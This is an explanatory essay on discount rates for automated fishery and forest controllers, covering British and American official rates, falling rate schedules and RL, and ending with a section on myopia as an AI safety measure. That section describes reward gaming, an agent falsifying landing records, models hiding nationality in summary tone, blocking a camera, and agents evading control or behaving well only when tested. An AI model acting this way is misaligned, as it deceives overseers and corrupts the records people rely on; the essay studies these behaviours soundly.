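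The same four researchers later surveyed philosophers and reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2023 that they and the economists supported similar climate policies for different reasons. A fisheries ministry may therefore be able to get agreement on a rate of around 2% without settling the ethics first. However, these surveys asked about public projects in general, and a single rate for everything may not suit natural resources.

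### When nature grows scarcer

Factories can make more phones every year, but nobody can make more ocean. If goods become plentiful while ecosystems stay the same or shrink, people will give up more goods to keep a given piece of nature. In a common model, the price of nature relative to goods rises each year by

(growth of goods − growth of nature) / σ

where σ (sigma) measures how easily goods can replace nature in people's lives. Suppose goods grow by 1.5% a year and ecosystems don't grow at all. With σ = 1, the relative price of nature rises by 1.5% a year. With σ = 0.5, which means that goods are a poor replacement, it rises by 3%.

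A rising price cancels some or all of the discounting. At a 3% discount rate, £100 of benefits from wildlife fifty years away, valued at today's prices, is worth £23 today. If the price of those benefits rises by 1.5% a year, they are worth £48, the same as with a discount rate of about 1.5% and a constant price. If the price rises by 3% a year, they are worth the full £100.

A lower discount rate for an environmental project changes the value of everything in it, including goods that have not become scarcer. In a plan to restore a river, for example, it would give extra weight to the later costs of maintaining pumps and the later revenue from selling fish.

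HM Treasury's *Environmental Discount Rate Review* (2021) reached the same conclusion after consulting academic experts. It rejected a separate environmental rate as an imprecise way to account for scarcity and for how hard nature is to replace. It said officials should instead raise the prices they put on environmental benefits over the life of a project.

The two methods can also lead a controller to different quotas. Suppose the controller of the slow stock discounts at 3%, and the public values each living tonne at 0.01 a year when a landed tonne sells for 1. The best escapement is then 30 tonnes. If the public's valuation grows by 1.5% a year, it doubles in about 47 years, and the best escapement rises gradually to 40 tonnes over that time. Cutting the discount rate to 2% instead would require 40 tonnes immediately, so today's fishers would have to catch less because of a scarcity that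 has not yet developed.

Adjusting prices also has a weakness, because σ is hard to estimate. If the true value is 0.5 and officials assume 1, they will raise prices at half the correct rate. Freeman and Groom recommend that ecosystem prices rise at the same rate as incomes by default, which in this model is right if σ is 1 and the ecosystem is stable. They would make exceptions where no amount of goods can replace what is lost. In those cases, officials could base the price on the cost of meeting a legal target, as the Treasury already does for carbon emissions.

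For extinction, they prefer methods that count the value of keeping options open. Suppose that selling a whole stock brings in 100 today, and that in a year scientists will know whether the living stock is worth 150 or only 40, which are equally likely. A manager who waits can keep the stock if it turns out to be worth 150 and sell it for 100 if not. Waiting is therefore worth 125 on average, or 121 today at a discount rate of 3%, and it is still better than selling now at a rate of 20%. A controller can work this out only if its simulator includes the scientists' findings. If the designer gives it only the living stock's average value of 95, it will sell now, because 95 is less than 100.

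### The British review of 2026

Before 2003, the British government based its discount rate on what money would have earned in the private sector, according to HM Treasury's background to the review. It then adopted the Ramsey rule in the Green Book, its guidance on judging public projects. Freeman and Groom's recommendations, published on 30 June 2026, keep this approach but change most of the numbers.

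| Component | Old Green Book | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Effect of rising wealth (η × g) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Rate for safe benefits | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
| Addition for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The disaster adjustment lowers the rate because a guaranteed benefit is especially valuable if the economy might collapse before it arrives. Freeman and Groom raised their rate from 1.875% to 2% after comparing their result with bond yields, a new survey and other countries' guidance. They warn against taking the Ramsey rule too literally, since it is a simplified model whose inputs are hard to measure.

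The old rate included 1% for risk to cover hazards such as catastrophes and the chance that a project becomes obsolete. The new rate also includes 1% for risk, but now because most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least. Estimates of this addition were about 0.5% from welfare theory, 1.9% from market data, and about 1% from a survey.

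Projects that pay off mainly in national disasters, such as preparations for a pandemic, would get a rate of only 1.5%. All these rates fall for benefits more than 30 years away. Freeman and Groom also advise against testing projects at several discount rates. For projects that affect later generations, officials would publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people can debate fairness separately. Publishing these figures would suit a fishery well, because a chart of expected catches over the next century would show a planned collapse that a single present value can hide.

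The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026) and published its formal response on 28 October. The main rate is now 3%, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. A benefit thirty years away is now counted at 41% of its value, compared with 36% at the old rate.

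### The American rates

The US government has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted a rate of 2% for judging regulations. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) bases this rate on the yield on ten-year government bonds, which had averaged 1.7% above consumer price inflation over thirty years. OMB added 0.3 points to allow for a different measure of inflation.

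*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that OMB withdrew its 2023 guidance on regulations in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, under which agencies use both 3% and 7%. The 7% rate reflects the average pre-tax return on private capital. In April 2025, OMB's director did the same for public investment, reinstating 1992 guidance with a standard rate of 7% (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OMB updated some other rates in March 2026, but they do not apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment (OMB, 2026).

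Federal water projects have their own discount rate, which the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) sets at 3.25% for the year ending 30 September 2026. An agency planning a dam could discount at 3.25% while another agency, writing a rule to protect fish in the same river, had to show results at 7%. A benefit to the river fifty years away would count for 20% of its full value in the first analysis and 3% in the second.

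These rates don't directly determine how many fish Americans may catch. Federal law requires fisheries managers to prevent overfishing, so they can't deplete a slow-growing stock just because doing so is profitable at a 7% discount rate. A controller that used the official rate without the legal limit could deplete the stock.

### Giving an official rate to a controller

A designer who wants to follow the British government could convert its 3% rate into a gamma of 0.971 with yearly steps or about 0.99992 with daily steps. But officials chose that rate for judging roads and hospitals, and several of the assumptions behind it may not hold for a controller.

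The extra 1% for risk may be too large for a fishery. Whether young fish survive depends mostly on weather, food supply and predators, which have little to do with the British economy. If the price of the fish is also steady, there is a good case for dropping most of the 1% and discounting at close to 2%, which would raise the target for the slow stock from 20 tonnes to 30. The case is weaker for an expensive fish that people mostly eat in restaurants, since its price probably falls in a recession. Freeman and Groom would let officials adjust the rate for a project's particular risks only when they have good evidence, because reliable British data on such risks are scarce.

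It is easy to count the same hazard in both the discount rate and the simulator. The old 3.5% rate included an unspecified allowance for obsolescence and catastrophe, so a designer who used it with a simulator in which the fishery could close or collapse would have counted some of those hazards twice. Freeman and Groom recommend moving obsolescence out of the discount rate and into the estimates of costs and benefits, which corresponds to putting it in the controller's transition rule. A time limit in training can still add another hazard, as it may have done for the fishery agents.

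According to an argument from 2025, extinction risk makes people impatient, because those who doubt there will be a future have less reason to invest in one. If they then spend less on preventing disaster, the risk grows and they become even more impatient.

A designer can create the same spiral in a fishery by adding the risk of collapse to the discount rate. Suppose the basic rate is 1% and the slow stock has a 2% yearly risk of collapse. The combined rate of about 3% lowers the target from 40 tonnes to 20. If the smaller stock has a 4% yearly risk, updating the rate raises it to 5%, and the target falls to zero. The designer can avoid this by putting the risk in the transition rule instead.

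The discount rate also depends on the units of the reward. The ηg part of the Ramsey rule applies to money, because money does less good as people get richer. If the reward already measures wellbeing, the rate should leave that part out. The old Green Book did this for health, which it discounted at 1.5% instead of 3.5%. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money, let its price rise each year, and discount it like everything else. They calculate that under the old rules, a price rise of about 2% a year would give almost the same answer as the 1.5% rate.

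Official rates also exclude inflation, as the White House's *Valuing the future* (2024) explains. If a controller's reward is measured in market prices that rise by 2% a year with inflation, it needs a rate of about 5.1% to match the Treasury's 3%. If the reward is measured in tonnes of fish or constant prices, 3% is already correct, and adding inflation would make the controller discount the future too heavily.

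A project's size also matters, because a standard discount rate suits projects too small to change how fast people's incomes grow. One fishery is tiny compared with the British economy, but it may support most of a coastal town, and an aquifer may support most of a farming region. Freeman and Groom recommend replacing the standard rate with a full analysis of welfare for the largest and most complex projects. For poorer regions, they would keep the national rate and give more weight to benefits for people with low incomes. With their η of 1.25, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. A controller could use such weights in its reward, and they would matter more if the town were falling further behind the rest of the country.

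The hardest case is a controller that belongs to a private company. If the company wants a return of 10% and the public discount rate is 3%, the company and the public will have similar targets for the fast stock, at 40 and 47 tonnes respectively. For the slow stock, the company would keep nothing and the public would keep 20 tonnes.

Impatience explains only part of this gap. Freeman and Groom note that a company's cost of capital includes a reward for risk, so comparing it with the yield on safe bonds is misleading. Companies also face taxes and other costs that a government can ignore, they add. Their market-based estimate for an average public project would still be only about 3.9% (the safe rate of 2% plus 1.9% for risk), so the ordinary risks of such projects probably don't fully explain why a company demands 10%.

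A government could try to close the gap by paying the company for the fish it leaves in the water. With a 10% discount rate, the company would need 0.07 a year per tonne to aim for 20 tonnes of the slow stock. That comes to 1.4 a year, more than the 0.8 that the stock's sustainable yearly catch is worth. Requiring a minimum escapement in the fishing licence would cost the government far less, but the company would lose the income from selling the stock. The government could check compliance by surveying the fish, without seeing the controller's gamma.

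## Can an agent follow a discount rate that falls with distance in time?

The British government discounts the first 30 years of a project at one yearly rate and later years at lower ones. A controller can easily plan with such a schedule, but it may not follow the plan. Years that were distant at the start eventually become the near future, where the higher rate applies. Unless the designer prevents it, the controller can keep postponing the conservation it plans for later.

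### Why the rate should fall

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known argument for falling rates in 1998. Nobody knows the right discount rate for the next two centuries. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Weitzman averaged the discount factors rather than the rates, whose average is 4%, because we multiply future benefits by the factors.

| Years away | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Constant rate that gives this average |
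|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% | 50.8% | 70.7% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 60.8% | 3.4% | 32.1% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 13.7% | 0.0001% | 6.8% | 1.4% |

At 200 years, almost all of the average comes from the 1% case. A constant 4% rate would give a weight of 0.04%, about 1/170 of that average.

Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a similar calculation gives the opposite answer. One unit invested for 200 years grows to about 7 units at 1% and 750,000 at 7%. The average is about 376,000, equivalent to 6.6% a year, so the highest rate seems to dominate. Gollier and Weitzman settled the puzzle in 2010. If investments earn only 1%, people in 200 years will be poorer than if they earn 7%, and each extra unit will do them more good. When the calculation includes this effect, both methods favour a falling rate.

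The uncertainty also has to be about something lasting. If the rate jumped at random between 1% and 7% every year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and a constant 3.9% would be right at every distance in time. Freeman and Groom found that British consumption growth since 1830 varied too little, and its ups and downs were too brief, to justify much of a fall in the rate. They found a larger fall only when they allowed for the possibility that growth settles into a long slow period. The rate for safe benefits then fell by 0.75 percentage points over a century, and little after that.

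### The British schedule

In 2003, Britain adopted discount rates that fall for more distant years. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force at the start of 2026, justifies them by uncertainty about the values used to set the main rate. Each rate applies only to its own range of years, so a benefit in year 40 is discounted at 3.5% for thirty years and at 3% for ten.

| Years from the start of the project | Rate at the start of 2026 | Rate that Freeman and Groom recommended |
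|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| *Weight on a benefit in year 100* | *5.1%* | *7.8%* |

The schedule stops at year 125 because the Treasury has limited its calculations to 125 years since 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025). For later years, Freeman and Groom recommend a full welfare analysis, because tiny changes in the assumptions can completely change the answer.

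The older schedule is out of date now that the main rate has fallen to 3%. The University of York reports that the government announced other changes to the discount rate at the same time, but the last column shows the reviewers' advice, which may not be current policy.

### A forest that never reaches year 40

Suppose a public forest can yield 100 units of timber in year 35 or 118 units in year 40. Under the schedule from the start of 2026, all five years between the two harvests fall in the 3% band. Waiting is better if the later harvest is more than 1.03⁵, or about 1.16, times the earlier one. It is 1.18 times as large, so the agent plans to wait.

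In year 35 the agent plans again. The same five years are now the first five of its plan, where the rate is 3.5%. To justify waiting, the later harvest would have to be 1.035⁵, or about 1.19, times as large, so the agent fells the trees and takes the 100 units. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, because the agent changes its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened to the forest or the price of timber.

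A constant discount rate can't cause such a reversal, because a five-year wait reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion whenever the wait begins. Tannira and Bettencourt make the same point about rewards that grow at a constant rate. If waiting is worthwhile at the start, it remains so.

An agent that replans every year would switch to the earlier harvest in year 9, when four of the five years have moved into the 3.5% band. Judged by its first plan, the mistake is small, because the later harvest is worth less than 2% more than the earlier one under that plan.

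The same schedule does more harm to the slow fish stock from the earlier examples, which grows by at most 5% a year. With no harvest costs, the best escapement is 15 tonnes at a discount rate of 3.5%, 20 tonnes at 3% and 25 tonnes at 2.5%. The best plan today therefore keeps the stock at 15 tonnes for most of the first 30 years, then closes the fishery for about seven years so that the stock can grow to 20. Another closure around year 75 brings it to 25. A controller that restarts the schedule every year keeps the stock at 15 tonnes for ever, because the first closure in each new plan is still almost 30 years away.

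### Changing a plan for good reasons

A forester who fells early because bark beetles have arrived is acting consistently, because the original planner would have agreed to include the instruction "fell early if beetles arrive". Felling early only because year 35 has come is inconsistent, since the planner knew that year would come and still wanted to wait.

New evidence about the discount rate can also be a good reason to change a plan. The cut in the British rate to 3%, for example, was partly due to a lower estimate of economic growth. A forester who learned of this cut in year 35 would be right to wait for the 118 units. But a new schedule that restarts with every plan has the same flaw as the old one. Under Freeman and Groom's rates, a later harvest of 115 units is worth waiting for when judged from today, but not from year 35.

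Weitzman's argument doesn't require anyone to restart the schedule of falling rates at a later date. If the true rate is either 1% or 7%, people will probably know more about which it is in 35 years. A forester can plan to wait if it turns out to be 1% and to fell the trees if it turns out to be 7%, and will have no reason to abandon that plan. The inconsistency comes from ignoring 35 years of evidence and treating the two rates as equally likely again.

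Sometimes the passing of time is evidence about the risk that justifies discounting. Suppose a controller discounts only because an unrelated change of policy might close the fishery, and the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. If the fishery is still open after 50 years, the chance that the risk is 1% has risen from 50% to about 95%. A controller that updates its estimate in this way will discount the next year at about the low rate it originally planned to use for that year, so its plan and its later choices agree. It only has to remember how long the fishery has stayed open.

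### Commit, replan or plan around later choices

The simplest way to keep an agent to its plan when it has learned nothing new is to attach the discount rates to calendar years. A controller that started in 2026 would use 3.5% until 2056, 3% until 2101 and 2.5% after that. In 2061 it would still discount at 3% and wait for the larger harvest. The designer has fixed the weights on future years but not the controller's actions, so it could still respond to beetles.

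Governments find it harder than programs do to keep to the original schedule of rates. The Treasury's guidance counts years from the start of each proposal, so officials who make a new assessment of the forest in 2061 would start again at the highest rate. They might also ask why 2026 should remain year zero when they are just as uncertain about their future as officials in 2026 were about theirs.

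An agent that replans naively can waste money as well as timber. At the start, the later harvest is worth 31.3 units and the earlier one 30.7. If the later harvest requires preparation that costs 0.5 units today, the agent pays for it, but then fells the trees in year 35 and gets no benefit from the preparation.

A more sophisticated agent predicts that it will fell the trees in year 35 and plans accordingly. It refuses to give up 0.5 units for the preparation, but it would give up the same amount for a contract that forbids felling before year 40. A designer may not want a controller to have this incentive, since the forest's managers could have good reasons to fell early.

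Ekeland, Sumaila and Pareja (2011), in *Sustainable fisheries management*, apply planning around later choices to a fishery. They imagine a long succession of managers, each of whom sets the catch for a brief moment and can't bind the next. They look for an equilibrium, which is a policy that no manager wants to depart from as long as the later ones follow it.

The discount rate in their model varies because people discount their own later income at one rate and the income of people not yet born at another. Adding the two gives a combined rate that changes with distance in time. In one example, fishers discount their own income at 4%, and 2.5% of the population is replaced each year. The equilibrium policy is the one a single owner would choose with a constant rate of 1.5% (4% minus 2.5%). For the slow stock without harvest costs, this raises the target from 10 tonnes to 35.

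The rate in that example rises with distance in time. *Equilibrium management of fisheries with altruistic overlapping generations* (Ekeland, Karp and Sumaila, 2011) uses a later version of the model that also covers falling rates. It assumes a stable population with an average lifetime of 77 years, whose members discount their own income at 2%, apart from the risk of dying. The combined rate starts at 2%, then falls towards 0.5% if these people discount the income of the unborn at 0.5%, or rises towards 3.3% if they discount it at 6%.

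The equilibrium is the same in both cases. The managers act like a single owner with a constant discount rate of 2%, whose target for the slow stock is 30 tonnes. This holds however much they care about the unborn, as long as they care at all. If they don't, the rate is 3.3% and the target drops to 17 tonnes.

The reason is that no manager can save fish for the distant future. If one manager leaves an extra tonne in the water, the next manager will catch it almost immediately, along with any weight it has gained. So only the discount rate for the very near future matters, and that rate is 2% in both cases.

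Planning around later choices avoids wasted preparations, but in this model it doesn't leave any more fish. Managers who discount the unborn at 0.5% would like the stock to rise gradually towards 45 tonnes, but they keep it at 30, as would managers who replanned naively. Under the old British schedule, both approaches keep 15 tonnes. Ekeland and colleagues note that their results depend on profit being proportional to the catch. If a large catch lowered the price, the next manager would catch the extra tonne over several years, and the discount rates for those years would start to matter.

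Committing looks like the best of the three options for an automated controller, because a program can store a table of dates and rates. Successive governments, by contrast, may be unable to bind one another.

### What reinforcement learning assumes

Standard RL methods have a constant discount rate built in. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of an action as

reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

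This works because the weight the agent gives each later reward today is exactly γ times the weight it will give that reward at the next step. The British schedule breaks this pattern. Today's plan discounts the step from year 30 to year 31 at 3%, but next year's plan will discount the same step at 3.5%, because it will then run from year 29 to year 30.

A designer can repair the formula by adding the date to the agent's inputs and using a different gamma for each period. For the old schedule, gamma would be 0.966 until 2056, 0.971 until 2101 and 0.976 after that. The agent then learns the plan that a committed manager would follow.

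In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues took a different approach to get agents to use *hyperbolic* discounting, which psychologists often find in people and animals. It follows the 1/(1 + kD) formula from the patience questionnaire described earlier, so the discount rate falls as the delay grows. They trained one neural network to estimate values for many gammas at once, each with the usual formula. They then took a weighted average of the estimates, which is Weitzman's averaging with many rates instead of two, and the result comes close to the hyperbolic curve.

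The most useful finding was that learning values over many horizons at once often improved a strong Atari agent's scores, whether or not the agent used the hyperbolic average to choose its actions. The Atari results are therefore good evidence for training with several discount factors, but weak evidence for using falling discount rates.

An agent that averages the estimates with the same weights at every step is also a naive replanner. To keep to its first plan, it would have to shift weight towards the higher gammas as time passes. If it starts with equal weights on the 1% and 7% estimates, about 95% of the weight should be on the 1% estimate after 50 years. The controller that learns about the risk of closure makes the same shift.

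Another problem is that ordinary Q-learning estimates the value for each gamma as if the agent will act on that gamma alone from the next step onwards. This is correct if the agent is about to find out which rate is true, but if it will keep acting on the average, the estimates assume future actions that it won't take.

Later work has dealt with inconsistency more directly. In 2022 Matthias Schultheis, Constantin Rothkopf and Heinz Koeppl extended continuous-time RL to any discount function, and showed how to infer the function from an agent's decisions. In 2024 S. R. Eshwar and colleagues proposed an algorithm that learns an equilibrium between the agent's present and later choices, much like the one in the fishery models. They tested it on the problem of how much stock to order for a warehouse, which plays out much faster than managing fish or timber.

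The calendar method needs no new algorithm, but its gammas must be precise. With daily steps, the old British rates of 3.5%, 3% and 2.5% correspond to gammas of about 0.999906, 0.999919 and 0.999932. Rounding these to four decimal places gives 0.9999 for all three, so the discount rate no longer falls.

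## Does a short planning horizon make an agent safer?

Some AI safety researchers recommend a short horizon, which earlier sections described as a fault or, at best, an acceptable drawback in exchange for stable learning. They are concerned about agents far more capable than a quota controller. Such agents could do harm through long plans that people fail to notice or understand.

### The argument for myopia

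The argument runs as follows:

1. Many harmful strategies cost something now and pay off later. An agent may game its reward, which means scoring well in a way the designer didn't intend. It may also gain influence over money, data or the people who could switch it off.
2. An agent that optimises only over a short span gets no credit for a payoff beyond it.
3. Such an agent therefore has no incentive to begin these strategies, even if it could carry them out.

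Suppose a ministry lets a general-purpose agent run a fishery and rewards it for the landings in the official records. The agent can send emails and write programs, and it could gain control of the records by giving up 1 tonne of reward a year for three years. It could then add 5 fictitious tonnes to every later year. This scheme lowers the agent's total reward by 3 tonnes over a three-year planning horizon but raises it by 2 tonnes over a four-year one.

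Discounting protects the records much less than this kind of cut-off does. An agent with no end date breaks even on the scheme when (1 + δ)³ = 6, where δ is the annual discount rate, so it gains from the scheme at any rate below about 82%.

The argument covers only harmful actions that are rewarded late. A short horizon doesn't remove a chatbot's incentive to flatter its user for an immediate good rating, or an agent's incentive to falsify landing records it can already access.

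### Training, planning and indifference

A designer can shorten the horizon in the training objective, so that the algorithm credits each action only with rewards that arrive within a few steps. The designer can also limit how far the agent looks ahead when it runs. The safety argument holds only if the agent is indifferent to events beyond the horizon, meaning that its predictions about them don't affect its choices.

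Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described an agent designed to be indifferent to its effects on the outside world in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The agent talks to one person in a sealed room and optimises only the reward from the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends, and then the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice would affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses. If it advised on a fishing quota, its reward would not depend on what later happened to the fish.

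Training an agent on a short-term objective doesn't ensure that it will be indifferent to later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested learning algorithms on a game that an agent plays against its past self. In each round, the agent can take a larger reward now, which lowers its next reward, or a smaller one now, which raises its next reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should always take the larger reward.

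Ordinary training produced learners that didn't invest in later rounds, but adding an outer layer of selection often produced learners that did. The researchers trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that invested in later rounds scored better over time, so the selection step favoured them. Q-learning sometimes produced learners that invested too. The researchers then rotated the learners through separate copies of the game so that none could benefit from its own investment. This fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

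A fishery designer could easily make the same mistake by training twenty quota agents with a gamma of 0 and then keeping the ones with the largest total catch over thirty years, which selects for patience.

### MONA

The best-known test of the argument is Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Their method trains the agent to maximise, at each step alone,

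immediate reward + approval

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come late, but only if the overseer can tell in advance that they are useful.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in the two that used a language model:

- **Writing code.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Ordinary RL taught it to write easy tests, so it scored well while its programs got worse. MONA produced a lower measured score but better programs.
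- **Judging loans.** The model had to summarise an application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary RL, the model hid nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
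- **Pushing boxes.** On a small grid, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it saw this happen. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in a second box. The MONA agent didn't.

These are good demonstrations that the mechanism works, but the researchers designed each setting so that cheating took more than one step. In the box game, they also found that a longer horizon made cheating more likely, but that the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when the overseer was less accurate.

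The overseer's approval has to be a forecast of an action's results. When approval depended instead on what happened after a frozen model finished the loan task, the agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to that model through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. An overseer who judges actions by their results gives the agent a reason to produce those results by any means, including ones the overseer doesn't understand.

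*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried to make the overseer more realistic by replacing a perfect one with simple classifiers trained on sample runs. In the original data for a neural-network version of the box game, ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. The best agent trained with a classifier as overseer also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

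This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original study. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have produced useful behaviour or brought the cheating back.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee safety. It doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, and it leaves the agent an incentive to mislead the overseer who gives the approval. A model may also have acquired aims from other parts of its training. Even with perfect optimisation, a short-sighted agent can end up carrying out a long scheme if the early steps happen to earn reward. They give an example in which looking one step ahead earns a total reward of 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always mean a higher reward.

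Agents trained with MONA also miss good strategies that no overseer would foresee. The researchers therefore advised in early 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time, and preferred better monitoring until agents can hide what they are doing.

### Planning only a few steps ahead

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds the short horizon into the planner. The agent uses receding-horizon control, looking ahead N steps with no terminal value.

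Holtman gives three reasons to expect a short planning horizon to make an agent safer. The agent won't invest in new capabilities that pay off only beyond its horizon of N steps, which makes its actions easier for people to interpret. Mistakes in how the reward values the distant future do no immediate harm. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness. For an agent managing a slow-growing fish stock, the second reason becomes an argument against a short horizon, because ignoring the distant future is itself a mistake.

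These reasons come from analysing a design. Writing about a related agent with an emergency stop button, Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce the risk to zero in a complex environment, so designers need several independent safeguards.

Short-sighted agents may also know less about their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can be optimal at every one-step goal without its choices revealing anything about the size of the transition probabilities. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

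Longer goals are different. Suppose an agent can handle any goal with up to n stages, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − f times the best possible. Anyone who can question the agent about enough goals can then recover the probability P of each transition with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))]

If P = 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.10 with 51 stages and 0.05 with 201. The researchers tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them.

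The theorem gives only limited support for making agents myopic. A one-step agent need not contain a model of the world, but it still can. A language model trained on text about fisheries and governments retains that knowledge even if its later training is short-horizon. Long-horizon competence also has a safety advantage, since inspectors could in principle extract the agent's world model and check it. The theorem is further limited for fisheries because its proof, like the guarantee for differential Q-learning, doesn't allow for extinction.

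### The proposal to ban capable long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) draws a policy conclusion from the same worry. The paper defines a *long-term planning agent* as a program designed to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. A very capable agent given the goal of maximising reward has a strong incentive to remove people's control over it if they might one day withhold the reward.

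Tests are unlikely to reveal that a long-term planning agent is dangerous, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

One objection is that the ban would stop some harmless and useful agents. Cohen accepted this in the interview, but replied that nobody yet knows how to tell them apart from the dangerous ones, and that governments can't safely wait to find out. This reply is reasonable for agents that could escape human control, since allowing one might be an irreversible mistake, but it is much weaker for agents that couldn't.

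The proposal therefore depends on measuring capability, for which Cohen suggested using lists of dangerous abilities and the amount of computation used in training. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) objects that much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation at run time. An agent could stay under a training limit and still plan far ahead. Osogami would instead limit how many consecutive actions an agent may take without human involvement, and raise the limit gradually as experience shows that shorter sequences are safe.

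Limiting how many actions an agent can take between human approvals doesn't shorten its planning horizon. This suits a controller that sets fishing quotas, which could plan for a century and still wait for an official's approval every year. But the number of actions is a poor measure of danger for natural resources. An hourly reservoir controller takes 8,760 actions a year, most of them trivial, while a single quota can allow a fleet to catch an entire stock.

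Others reject the whole argument as speculation, and Cohen complained that many academics do so without saying which step is wrong. They could reasonably question the assumption that a trained agent will pursue reward itself, since Cohen also said in the interview that the chatbots of 2024 got most of their ability from imitating human text. Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate from the ban.

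A program that plans fishing quotas over thirty years fits the definition of a long-term planning agent, but the ban wouldn't apply to it because it can't escape anyone's control.

### What happens to the fish

Leaving fish in the sea and taking over the landing records both require the agent to give up reward now to get more later, so an agent that gives no weight to later rewards does neither.

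Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state after the current step. The method is designed to remove that incentive, but next year's fish stock is one of those later states. The agent would leave fish for next year only if it were rewarded for doing so, either through the overseer's approval or through another design that adds long-run value.

Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change something is different from having an incentive to preserve it. They were writing about people's preferences, toward which they often want an algorithm to be neutral. But a fishing fleet changes the fish stock every day, and a controller that is neutral about the stock will not protect it. In their game, an agent passes the safety test by always taking the larger immediate reward, even though this reduces its later self's reward, so a quota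 agent that passed would overfish.

A look-ahead of a few years falls between these extremes. Suppose the agent manages the slow stock from the earlier examples, starting at 100 tonnes, with a fleet that can land 10 tonnes a season. It doesn't discount, makes a new plan every year and gives no value to fish left at the end of a plan, and harvesting costs nothing. The last column shows how much the agent gains within the same look-ahead by taking over the records.

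| Look-ahead | Stock eventually left after each harvest (tonnes) | Lasting yearly catch (tonnes) | Gain from taking over the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 years | 10 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 3 years | 19 | 0.8 | −3 |
| 4 years | 28 | 1.0 | +2 |
| 7 years | 50 | 1.25 | +17 |

Fish that the fleet can't land before the plan ends are worthless to the agent, so it reduces the stock until the fleet could catch the rest in time. A three-year horizon makes the scheme unprofitable but gives up about 40% of the largest sustainable catch, while a seven-year horizon achieves the full catch but makes the scheme very attractive. No horizon in this example protects both the fish and the records.

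Discounting makes the conflict worse. Only a discount rate above 82% deters the scheme, but the agent liquidates the slow stock at 5% and even the fast stock at 50%. Because a slow stock returns so little, an agent with a rising discount rate stops conserving it long before schemes become unprofitable. The order can reverse if the scheme yields little enough. If it added only 0.1 tonnes a year to the records, a 4% rate would deter it and still leave 10 tonnes of the slow stock.

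### Which controllers need to be short-sighted?

A short planning horizon adds little safety to an agent that only sets fishing quotas. Farquhar and colleagues list other ways to prevent reward gaming, including keeping an agent in a well-understood environment and restricting it to low-risk actions. They consider these methods unsuitable for general-purpose AI, but the methods suit a program that outputs one number a year. If its simulator contains fish and boats but no officials, training can't teach it to influence officials, however long its horizon. Its quotas still need a limit, such as a minimum escapement, because a bad quota can destroy a stock even when the agent isn't gaming its reward.

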